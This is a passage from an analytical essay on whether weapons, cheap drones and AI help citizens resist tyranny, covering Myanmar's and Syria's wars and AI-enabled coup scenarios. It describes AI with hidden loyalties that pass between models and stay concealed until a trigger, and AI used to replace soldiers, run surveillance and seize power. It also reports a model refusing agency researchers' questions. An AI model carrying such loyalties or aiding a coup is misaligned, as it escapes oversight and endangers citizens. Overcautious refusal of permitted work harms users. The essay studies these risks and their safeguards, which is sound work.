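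Some evidence suggests that a ruler with better weapons is harder to remove. The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* describes a study of regimes between 1820 and 2010, which found that access to military technology helped autocrats avoid democratisation. Uprisings contributed to two-thirds of successful democratisations, but rulers suppressed many more uprisings. This evidence does not establish that people could offset a ruler's aircraft by owning more rifles.

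### Government after victory

Removing a ruler may only replace him with another. According to Levine's notes on *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the 2011 book by Chenoweth and Stephan, countries with successful nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to become durable and peaceful democracies than countries that had experienced violence. One likely reason is that a victorious rebel army already has troops, commanders and a habit of secrecy, and its rivals may have no means of restraining it.

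Rebels took power in Uganda, Ethiopia, Eritrea and Rwanda between 1986 and 1994, and none scored above 0.16 on V-Dem's index for 2025. Eritrea scored lowest in the world. But Costa Rica, where rebels won a short civil war in 1948, scored 0.81. The rebels abolished the army and handed power to an elected president the following year.

Peaceful victories haven't always lasted either. Stephan and Chenoweth opened their article with six recent successes, in Serbia, Madagascar, Georgia, Ukraine, Lebanon and Nepal. In 2025 Nepal scored 0.50, and the other five scored between 0.19 and 0.28, though Ukraine was fighting a Russian invasion. The six still did better on average than the four African countries, but places where peaceful protest can succeed may already have the parties, newspapers and courts that a democracy needs. That makes it hard to know how much of their later freedom came from peaceful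 protest itself.

### The campaigns that never happened

Stephan and Chenoweth's data cover only campaigns that took place. Like the historical record, they omit rulers who held back from tyranny because they feared a general strike or an armed revolt, so neither the 53 per cent nor the 26 per cent success rate measures deterrence.

A study of deterrence would have to start with countries that are still democratic and measure how often their leaders try to take more power. V-Dem has some of the necessary data. Nord and colleagues cite a count of 105 episodes of growing autocracy in 75 countries over the past 25 years. Researchers could check whether such episodes begin less often where more people own guns, allowing for wealth and the strength of the state. But they would need reliable figures on gun ownership from before each episode, and the Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings*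 still relies on estimates for 2017.

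## Do cheap drones restore the balance between people and state?

Small drones are too new for comparisons across many countries, so most of the evidence comes from a few recent wars. They resemble the musket in Orwell's account, since people can learn to fly them in weeks and use them to destroy far more expensive equipment. Quigley counted a weapon as cheap if an ordinary man could save enough to buy it within a year. In Myanmar, agricultural drones of the kind that rebels use in combat cost about $3,000 in 2023, according to *The war from the sky* (2025), a report by the conflict-data organisation ACLED. The country's output per person is little more than $1,000 a year. Camera drones cost much less, but few people there could have bought an agricultural drone alone. A village or a group of emigrants sending money home could, so these drones mainly help people who already belong to an organised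 group.

### Myanmar's uprising

Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021 and killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. Many young protesters then formed local militias called People's Defence Forces. They allied with ethnic armies, some of which had fought for autonomy for decades. The army had jets, artillery and about 350,000 personnel, while some of the new groups had almost no guns.

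Drones were rare in the country before the coup, so they can't have made the generals hesitate. Weapons that people improvise after a coup can deter it only if the plotters foresee them. A general planning a coup elsewhere may now expect drones.

Home-made bombs caused most of the Myanmar army's early casualties, according to *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026). Drones allowed the rebels to attack checkpoints and bases that had been out of their reach. Videos of the attacks attracted donations and encouraged others to fight. They showed the regime's opponents that others were already resisting, which makes joining safer in Kuran's model. That message may have mattered as much as the damage. ACLED recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups between December 2021 and mid-2025. The true number is higher, because ACLED combines strikes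 on the same place on the same day and leaves out those that happen during battles.

By mid-2023 the resistance controlled a good deal of countryside but lacked the ammunition, heavy weapons and coordination to take well-defended towns. In October three ethnic armies launched a joint offensive, Operation 1027. They had been buying drones from Chinese shops for months and probably used them to drop more than 20,000 bombs. They also captured artillery and used it in later attacks. Other groups followed, and the resistance took nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of 2024. By the end of that year the army had stable control of only 21 per cent of the country, according to a BBC estimate that Arnold cites.

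Arnold calls drones essential to these victories, but the People's Defence Forces had flown them for almost two years without taking many towns. The ethnic armies added experienced infantry, a common plan and enough money to use drones in large numbers. The New Indian Express' *Once on the back foot, Myanmar's military now looks set to resume* explains that China also supported the offensive at first, because the military government had let criminal gangs flourish near the border.

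### The army's answer

Orwell thought a simple weapon helped the weak only until somebody found an answer to it. Myanmar's army found several answers to the rebels' drones in about three years. In mid-2024 it bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China, and in July it set up a directorate to train soldiers to use them. Such drones are a minor purchase for a government, even if a village can only just afford one. At the price the rebels paid in 2023, 3,000 drones would cost $9 million, while Russia supplied the army with over $400 million worth of arms in the first two years after the coup.

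The army also installed jammers, which cut the link between a drone and its operator, at almost all its major bases. One small group in the central region of Sagaing told ACLED that it had gone back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jamming. The Kachin Independence Army, a better-equipped ethnic force in the north, could overcome the jamming. In late 2024, at the army's request, China began to block exports of drones and parts to the rebels. Partly because of this, the price of the $3,000 drone rose to about $6,250.

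*Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar*, a briefing note, finds that the rebels' loose organisation encouraged new tactics but fragmented command. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) reports that the rebels were losing their advantage by July 2025. A tally in Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026), dated 25 February, attributes 40 drone strikes to the army and 12 to the People's Defence Forces.

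Most of the army's air power still came from ordinary aircraft. ACLED recorded 197 army airstrikes between January and May 2023, and 1,134 in the same months of 2025. Reconnaissance drones increasingly guided these strikes, according to The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, ‘human waves’* (2025). The army's drone strikes had killed at least 191 people by May 2025, including at least 158 civilians.

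The army also uses paramotors, which are cheap powered paragliders. Soldiers drop bombs from them by hand. The Guardian (2026) reports that incidents involving paramotors rose from 2 in 2024 to 353 in 2025. The Independent's *Myanmar military using paramotors and gyrocopters for aerial attacks on civilians* explains that they are slow and easy to shoot down, so the army mostly flies them over places where its opponents are poorly armed. This supports the case for ordinary guns, since a pilot takes a bigger risk over a village that has rifles and enough ammunition, though rifles do not protect the village from jets.

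### Where the war stands in late 2026

By August 2026 the army had retaken 22 of the 101 towns it had lost since the coup, according to figures from the think tank ISP-Myanmar in Al Jazeera's *Air raids, conscripts and China*. These towns made up only 9 per cent of the lost territory but included important trade routes. In Falam, a town near the Indian border, rebels held out for six months against about 1,000 soldiers and hundreds of airstrikes. The rebels say they left in April because they had run out of bullets.

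China helped Myanmar's army more than some experts had expected. In March 2025, *Too Little, Too Late* (Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung, 2025) said that Chinese aid might not turn the war in the army's favour. But during 2025 China helped to arrange ceasefires between the army and two of the three ethnic armies behind Operation 1027. Without these allies, the People's Defence Forces were short of weapons, ammunition and expertise. "We lost in politics", a 23-year-old rebel commander says in The Straits Times' *Myanmar’s pro-democracy revolution weakens five years on* (2026). Conscription also brought the army more than 100,000 men, according to E-International Relations' *Myanmar’s Civil War and the Neo-Authoritarian Bloc*. Drones helped the army recover, but probably less than conscription and China's diplomacy did.

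The rebels can still reach well-guarded targets. In September 2026 their drones reached an air base beside Mandalay's international airport, and the airport closed for at least two days. AP's *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base* reported no immediate evidence of damage. In November resistance officials said the army had begun using small attack drones near the Thai border. The army had lost many infantrymen there, and its stray artillery fire had drawn warnings from Thailand, according to Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026).

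That month the army also claimed to have captured a regional resistance headquarters and ten other bases. ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026) reports that nobody could independently confirm this, though nobody had challenged it. At the end of November, army attacks killed nearly 80 people in about a week, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar military strikes central heartland to crush resistance*.

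Analysts disagree about what will happen next. Morgan Michaels of the International Institute for Strategic Studies said in April that he expected the resistance movement to "peter out", although some armed groups would fight on until a political settlement. In *Misreading Myanmar's War*, Myers (2026) argues that the army's gains do not mean it is about to win. E-International Relations estimates that the army still controls less than half the country.

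In terms of the earlier model, the uprising raised R, the cost of repression, and for about a year it also raised q, the chance of overthrow. The coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, did not concede. He would probably lose a great deal by conceding, because in November 2024 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court requested a warrant for his arrest. In April 2026 he became president, after an election that excluded the main opposition parties.

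### Syria's eleven days

Syrian rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in less than two weeks. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that governed much of Idlib province in the north-west, attacked on 27 November 2024 and took Aleppo within days. Assad fled to Moscow on 8 December. HTS had a drone unit that struck vehicles and command posts. *The Washington Post* reported that Ukrainian intelligence had sent the rebels about 20 drone operators and 150 small drones a few weeks earlier, but that Western intelligence sources thought this help played only a modest role.

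Drones had hurt Assad's army before without bringing down his government. In October 2023 a drone attack on a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs killed at least 80 people. Over the following year his allies became much less able to help him, as Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him, and Russia was preoccupied with Ukraine. Many Syrian conscripts, who earned very little, took off their uniforms and went home. Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers four days before he fled.

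Drones probably sped up the retreat by killing officers and making soldiers feel exposed, but there is little reason to think they could have beaten an army that was willing to fight. HTS had also trained its forces for years in a province where Turkish troops helped to deter a government offensive. Assad's patrons failed to save him, while China had decided a few months earlier to support Myanmar's generals more openly. Foreign support may therefore explain more of the difference between the two wars than the drones do.

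The new Syrian government was not clearly a victory for an armed public either. The HTS leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president without a popular vote. In March 2025, fighting and massacres in the coastal region killed about 1,400 people, mostly civilians from the Alawite minority. Forces aligned with the new government committed many of the killings.

### What it takes to keep drones effective

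Ukraine has done more than any other country to show that cheap drones can hold off a larger army, but its success is weak evidence about what citizens could do against their own government, because Ukraine is a state with taxes, conscripts, factories and foreign aid. Its defence ministry said it had bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. The 2024 purchases averaged about 4,000 a day, more than Myanmar's army bought in its whole first batch.

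Ukraine needs these quantities partly because most drones miss. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the operator's skill and the part of the front. They still credited drones with around two-thirds of the Russian equipment Ukraine was damaging or destroying. At those failure rates, a group that can afford only ten drones may hit nothing.

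Each side in Ukraine also copies the other quickly. When jamming grew more effective, both armies began using drones controlled through a long, thin cable instead of by radio. Arnold notes that Myanmar's resistance groups made no similar change in 2025, though he expects them to. An army can pay engineers and pass on what its pilots learn to its factories, while small rebel groups often have to learn the same lessons separately.

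Drones differ from Orwell's musket mainly in their supply, because people could make muskets almost anywhere. Rebels can assemble drones locally, but many of the motors, batteries and electronics come from China, as do most finished consumer drones. Russia and Ukraine both depend on Chinese parts. Export controls don't stop every sale, because farmers and photographers buy the same products, and controls raised prices for Myanmar's rebels without ending their supply. But if the price doubles, a group with a fixed budget can buy only half as many drones, and jammers then bring down some of those.

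Popular movements may do better at finding targets. The BBC reported in 2024 that soldiers in Myanmar's army were spying for the resistance. Governments can buy better sensors, but they can't easily find sympathizers inside the resistance.

AI guidance could change several of these conditions. It lets a drone follow a target over the last part of its flight after losing contact with its operator, so jamming matters less and the pilot needs less skill. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that such guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent. The estimate relied largely on people involved in Ukraine's drone programme, who may be optimistic. If the rate rose from 15 to 75 per cent, a rebel group with 100 drones could expect 75 hits instead of 15, while a government with 10,000 drones could expect 7,500 instead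 of 1,500.

The ratio between the two sides stays the same in this example, so AI guidance favours the rebels only if they had suffered more from jamming or a shortage of pilots. In Myanmar, the rebels had suffered more from jamming, but the army has trouble keeping willing soldiers and would also benefit from a weapon that needs fewer skilled people. Whether AI guidance helps rebels more than governments may depend on how soon each gets it and whether the software spreads more easily than the drones.

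### Drones over protests and borders

A government can use even unarmed drones against its opponents. According to ACLED, Myanmar's army used surveillance drones extensively in 2021 while it was killing unarmed protesters. Chinese firms have since supplied it with facial recognition cameras. Someone who would join a crowd of a thousand because nobody could pick him out may stay at home if a camera can identify him. In Granovetter's terms, his threshold rises, which could weaken civil resistance as well as armed revolt.

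Drones used to guard a border can also be flown over a city. US Customs and Border Protection has flown large Predator drones along the border since 2005. It flew one over protests in Minneapolis in 2020 and used them again over Los Angeles in June 2025. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border in 2018. Indian police did the same in 2024 to protesting farmers, who flew kites to try to bring the drones down.

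Police drones can find missing people and show officers whether a suspect is armed before anyone confronts him, which may prevent a shooting. Protesters can also use drones to film the police, as they did during the 2016 oil pipeline protests at Standing Rock in North Dakota, until aviation regulators restricted flights over the area. American law generally bans private citizens from using jammers but lets some government agencies disable drones. So even where both sides own drones, the government may be the only side that can legally disable the other's.

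### Would a right to bear arms cover them?

An American who flew an armed drone would break federal aviation law before any court considered the Second Amendment. Since 2018 the law has prohibited people from flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon unless regulators authorise it, with a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. Explosives come under separate, stricter laws.

Supporters of a constitutional right to armed drones could start from *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), a stun gun case in which the Supreme Court repeated that the Second Amendment covers "bearable arms", including kinds that did not exist in 1791. Opponents can reply that bearing a weapon means carrying it, while a drone is useful because it operates away from its owner. Supporters might answer that a small drone fits in a backpack. But armed drones would also be hard to fit within *Heller*'s common-use test,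 although that test is circular. Opponents seem to have the stronger argument under current law, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on armed drones.

The case is stronger for a gun that uses AI to help its owner aim. In 2013, the American company TrackingPoint began selling rifles with a computerised sight that calculated when to fire at a target the shooter had marked. The owner still carried the rifle, chose the target and held the trigger, so in law it looks much like any other rifle with a sight.

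The right to own a gun that fires autonomously would be harder to defend in court. Since *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), governments have had to show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition. To justify a ban on autonomous guns, they could cite old bans, such as New Jersey's from 1771, on trap guns that fired when somebody touched a string. Federal law also defines a machine gun as one that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", which might cover a gun that kept shooting after its owner switched it on.

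The right to own an ordinary drone may matter more for resisting tyranny than the right to own an armed one. Myanmar's rebels started with farm equipment and camera drones that were already on sale. In December 2025 the US communications regulator stopped approving most new models of foreign-made drones on security grounds, although owners could keep flying their existing drones. If American manufacturers don't offer alternatives at a similar price, this could limit what citizens could improvise in a crisis more than a court ruling against armed drones would.

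## What changes when a ruler no longer needs human soldiers?

Even rulers with much better weapons than their subjects have needed people to use those weapons, and those people have sometimes refused. On 18 August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the state security service, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home. The next morning they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, climbed onto one of the tanks and called for a general strike. Tens of thousands of people, nearly all of them unarmed, gathered around the parliament building where Yeltsin had his office, and several tank crews came over to his side.

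The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August. A general who had inspected the defences warned of heavy bloodshed, the head of the air force opposed the plan, and officers of Alpha, the KGB unit that was to lead the assault, would not go in. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles, but the assault never took place. The next day the defence minister pulled the troops out and the coup collapsed.

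Two years earlier, a general's refusal had failed to stop a crackdown in Beijing. When China's leaders ordered the army into the capital in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, would not lead his men against the demonstrators. His superiors replaced him, and a court martial later sent him to prison for five years. On the night of 3 June, the 38th shot its way into the city from the west. Some other units moved slowly, and some soldiers abandoned their vehicles, but enough troops obeyed to carry out the crackdown. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand.

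A refusal stops a ruler only if he can't find somebody else to obey. If he needs one unit to storm a building, and each unit independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that every unit refuses is 64 per cent when he can ask two but only 11 per cent when he can ask ten. The Moscow plotters of 1991 had few suitable units and three days, while China's leaders in 1989 had two weeks and brought in perhaps 200,000 soldiers. In practice officers watch one another, so one refusal makes the next more likely. Those in Moscow also had an elected president to obey instead.

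Rulers have long tried to make police and soldiers less likely to refuse orders. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control. Officials are harder to replace quickly. When a right-wing coup drove Germany's government out of Berlin in March 1920, most senior civil servants would not work for the rebels, the central bank would not pay them, and a general strike shut down the city. The coup collapsed within five days. But the army's leaders had earlier refused to fire on the rebels, so soldiers' refusal doesn't always protect an elected government.

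### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. Its main concern is heads of state, military officials and the executives of leading AI companies.

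A ruler might get AI that openly obeys him. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a foreign crisis hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order from him, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty. A company's chief executive might replace his engineers with obedient AI and tell it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and one of these might eventually control military robots, having behaved well in every test until he gave the order.

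A small group might also keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to hack military systems, design weapons or plan a political takeover. Some of these methods would work even if the army had automated nothing. The group might not have to defeat the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

Forethought says that all of this requires AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. Some pieces have appeared since then, or existed already.

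| Route to a coup | Observed by late 2026 | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Ship defences that can fire at incoming missiles without a human decision each time | Robots that can replace infantry and police |
| Hidden loyalty | Experimental models that conceal a goal until a trigger appears | Loyalties that pass from model to model and survive expert audits |
| Exclusive access | Models with strong hacking skills that only chosen organisations may use | A lead big enough to overpower a state |

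Hacking has advanced the most. In spring 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, withheld its Mythos model from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their own systems first. This probably reduced the danger from criminals, but it also meant a private company decided who got protection first.

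Robot soldiers are the most speculative part of the argument. Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he says that most drones in Ukraine still have human pilots and do not cooperate with one another. He expects cooperating swarms to arrive over the next several decades. Forethought thinks change could come much faster once AI takes over weapons research, so the timing depends largely on how much AI speeds up research.

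### Repression without soldiers

The ruler in the earlier model conceded when q, the chance of overthrow, was 0.2, because he expected to lose 25 by repressing and only 20 by conceding. Robots might reduce R, his losses from repression itself, from 5 to 2, since fewer policemen would die and he would not have to bribe soldiers. If q also falls to 0.05, and L, his loss if overthrown, stays at 100, he expects to lose 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 by repressing. That is less than the 20 he would lose by conceding, so he represses even if citizens own as many guns as before.

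The fall in q comes partly from the loss of defections. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of successful violent ones involved large-scale defections. Suppose that none of these campaigns would have won without the defections, and that peaceful and armed campaigns both start with a 10 per cent chance of success. A ruler with robots would then face a q of 0.048 from peaceful campaigns and 0.068 from armed ones. These figures exaggerate the effect, because some of the campaigns would have won anyway.

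This partly supports defenders of private weapons, because guns would lose less of their value than marches would. But when R is 2, the ruler concedes only if q is above 0.18, and q is far below that for both kinds of campaign.

Robots also create new dangers for the ruler. Jamming or hacking could disable his whole force at once, and whoever builds or updates the software might turn the robots against him, so he has to trust his engineers instead of his generals. His allies have reason to worry too, because AI could replace them after a coup. A general asked to help install a ruler with a robot army should therefore refuse while the ruler still needs his help.

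### Finding the organisers first

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, one for every 180 residents, and more than 170,000 informers. People had to open the letters and listen to the telephone calls, and the Stasi still did not prevent a revolution. AI could do much of the reading and listening. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes a hypothetical secret police that is always watching, notices subtle connections and is hard to bribe. Forethought adds that governments have many legal powers they lack the staff to use, and that cheap AI would let them enforce minor laws against their opponents.

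Police in Xinjiang, in western China, already use a system that combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to flag people as suspicious. According to a leaked official bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and put 706 in criminal detention. The software was crude by today's standards, and the state still needed many police to make the arrests.

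Software that identifies likely rebels can be useful to a dictator even if it is inaccurate. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, 1,000 of whom are organising a revolt, and the software correctly flags 90 per cent of the organisers but also 1 per cent of everyone else. Its list would contain 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. A police force that has to convince a judge can do little with that list, but a ruler who is willing to detain everybody on it will catch most of the organisers. He may be able to stop the revolt by catching fewer. In Granovetter's crowd of a hundred, removing the one person who would have joined the instigator prevented the riot.

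Surveillance could also solve a problem Kuran identified, that a ruler can't see how many people secretly hate him. If private messages show that a revolt is likely, he may make concessions in time to prevent it, or he may arrest the people who sent them. But people who know that software reads their messages will hide their opinions more carefully, so the ruler may collect a great deal of data and still misjudge how many people oppose him.

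### Does a ruler still need people's consent?

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that a state's strength used to depend on its popularity, because the state needed mass armies and broad taxes. A state may be able to ignore mass protests if automated factories make its weapons and its income comes from infrastructure that few people operate. According to the essay, individual hackers and saboteurs would still threaten such a state.

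A commenter under the essay objects that occupying territory is harder than winning the war, because it requires people to accept the ruler's government, and robots are no better than riflemen at persuading them. He adds that a ruler can't get much out of a modern economy without the people's cooperation, and that governments lose such struggles 5 to 20 per cent of the time. He gives no source for that range, but in the model the two ends lead to different decisions. With R = 2 and L = 100, repression costs 7 at the low end and 22 at the high end, so the ruler with a concession cost of 20 represses at 5 per cent and gives way at 20 per cent.

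Someone else replies that a ruler who wants resources doesn't need legitimacy, as long as his robots can secure the mines that supply material for more robots. The first commenter answers that no practical number of robots could do this against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace it. Another participant points out that they agree about almost everything except whether the ruler would be willing to do that.

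In February 1944 Soviet forces deported nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush to Central Asia in about a week. The possibility that soldiers would refuse orders did little to protect people they regarded as outsiders. But the operation took about 100,000 troops in the middle of a war. A ruler with robots would not need to find that many willing people, and he could also use the robots against his own ethnic group.

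Two past conflicts over mines and oil give some idea of what automated production would change. In 1988 landowners on Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, began blowing up power lines that served the Panguna copper mine, which earned more than a third of the country's export income. The mine closed the following year and has never reopened. The government sent troops and blockaded the island, and thousands of people died. In 1997 the government hired foreign mercenaries to help retake the area, but the commander of its army had them arrested, and the prime minister stepped aside. This supports the first commenter's argument, because a small hostile population made the mine worthless to the government.

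Angola's government, by contrast, fought a civil war from 1975 to 2002 with income largely from offshore oil. Rebels controlled much of the countryside but could not easily reach the platforms, which employed few local people. A ruler needs less consent when most of his income comes from a few places he can guard.

Automation could make more of the economy resemble an oil platform, where a few workers produce a lot. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, 80 of them through people's work, and half the workers go on strike. Output falls by 40. If machines produce 80 and people only 20, the same strike reduces output by 10. Lost production is part of R, so strikes would frighten the ruler much less. But automated factories need electricity, roads and spare parts, all of which saboteurs can attack.

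Robots could guard infrastructure such as power lines, but they wouldn't necessarily be cheap. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1. With one robot every 100 metres, guarding a 100-kilometre power line would cost about $158 million a year at $18 an hour and $9 million at $1. Many poor countries already pay human guards less than a dollar an hour. Their rulers would mainly gain obedience, which Papua New Guinea's government could not get from its army in 1997.

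Another commenter doubts that such a regime would last, because dictators surround themselves with flatterers, drive away talent and quarrel over the succession. Forethought fears that AI could avoid these problems by carrying out a dead ruler's wishes indefinitely, though nobody has evidence about that yet. The argument from cooperation is strong for today's economies, but it weakens as production needs fewer people, and a ruler's need for cooperation does little to protect people the ruler wants to remove anyway.

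### Can AI refuse an unlawful order?

If machines replace human soldiers, developers could try to build in the soldiers' capacity to refuse orders. Forethought recommends training military AI to follow the law and to reject orders that would help a coup. Scharre is wary of relying on a machine's judgement. He cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov distrusted the new system, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and reported a malfunction. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. His interviewer suggests that current language models can consider context and show caution, which older software couldn't.

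AI that refuses reliably might even be a better check than human soldiers. In the earlier example, each of the ten units had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, but because they decided separately, all ten refused only 11 per cent of the time. If a single model with the same 80 per cent chance controlled all ten, they would all refuse 80 per cent of the time. But a single flaw in the model's training, or a hidden loyalty, would then give the plotter every unit.

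It is also hard to tell an AI what counts as unlawful. The Moscow plotters said that Gorbachev was ill and that the vice president had taken over, as the constitution allowed. A robot would have had to work out that this was a lie. Forethought acknowledges that a ruler might use AI to write legal justifications that other AI systems accept. It tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a rebellion. It would be easier to test whether an AI follows this rule than whether it understands constitutional law. The rule would also keep soldiers able to refuse orders where refusal matters most, although a ruler who controlled the software could still remove it.

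Auditors would look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Developers could split the training work between teams, so that no single person could alter a model unnoticed. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model and regularly check that the model still matches it. These measures may fail if the developer's AI is much better at hiding loyalties than the auditors are at finding them.

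Shared control is meant to limit the damage if the other measures fail. Each human officer might command only a small group of robots, or several officials might have to approve a large operation. Armies could buy from several suppliers that use AI from different developers, and every weapon could have a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on its AI. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but expects them to stop people who would seize power only if it were easy. That seems plausible for executives and generals, but less so for a head of state, who may appoint the officials whose approval he needs.

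### Military autonomy in 2026

American policy does not require a human to approve every shot. A Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require human supervision, a way to stop each weapon and records of how it selects targets. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival bills, and it urges the military to make the most of autonomous systems. As of early December, Congress had not released the final defence bill, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that it might come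 within days.

The Pentagon plans to expand its use of drones and autonomous weapons before the rules are settled. Its budget request includes $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Pentagon also plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027, although Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not support it.

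The best-known refusal of the year came from a company, Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring its products from defence contracts. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

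The government argues that an elected commander-in-chief should decide how the military fights. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that control should "belong to the Commander-in-Chief and Department of War, not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials also fear that soldiers could die if AI stopped cooperating during an operation. The appeals court found this fear reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic later fixed the refusal problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

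The ruling is a problem for anyone who wants AI that refuses unlawful orders, because if the possibility of refusal makes a product a security risk, suppliers have a reason to sell AI that never refuses. But the court also relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it. That resembles Forethought's worry about hidden loyalties, since a developer who can change military AI could perhaps change whom it obeys. Citizens have good reason to want limits that a president can't switch off, and writing those limits into public law could also address governments' reasonable objection to a supplier having secret control. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

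OpenAI has set limits too. In July it published principles that bar the military from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These look much like the limits Anthropic insisted on, so the quarrel may have been partly about who enforces them.

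The government can replace a company that refuses to cooperate, just as it can replace a general who refuses. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products. The administration has also asked Congress for $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own.

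## Would giving everyone powerful AI check the powerful?

Companies, courts and governments are still arguing over who should control military AI, and ordinary citizens have little say. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wants to give citizens powerful AI of their own. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, he argues that superintelligence (AI that surpasses human ability) is most dangerous when a few people, companies or governments hold it. If everyone has it, he expects people with competing interests to check one another and their governments.

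Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford much better lawyers. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. If only one person had superintelligent hacking skills, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had them, people would use them to find and repair the flaws in their own systems.

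The lawyer example depends on a neutral judge and a loser who obeys the ruling. A ruler who has replaced the judges can lose every argument and still stay in power. Good lawyers for everyone would help more while the courts still work. If the police unlawfully detain 5,000 protesters and only 200 of them can find a lawyer, the government may have to defend 200 arrests. With AI lawyers, it might have to defend all 5,000, which raises R, the cost of repression, without the use of weapons.

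The cybersecurity example is stronger than the old case for guns in one respect. A rifle mostly protects its owner, but when someone finds a flaw in a popular program and its maker fixes it, everyone who installs the update is safer.

### A right to bear AI

Some American writers link technology directly to the Second Amendment. Boyle (2025), in *The Right to Bear Technology*, calls technology the "enforcement layer" for Americans' rights. She says arms are the only technology that any amendment gives people a right to, although the First Amendment protects "the press", a term that meant the printing machine before it meant journalism. She believes Americans have a right to use technology for expression, leverage and, if necessary, force.

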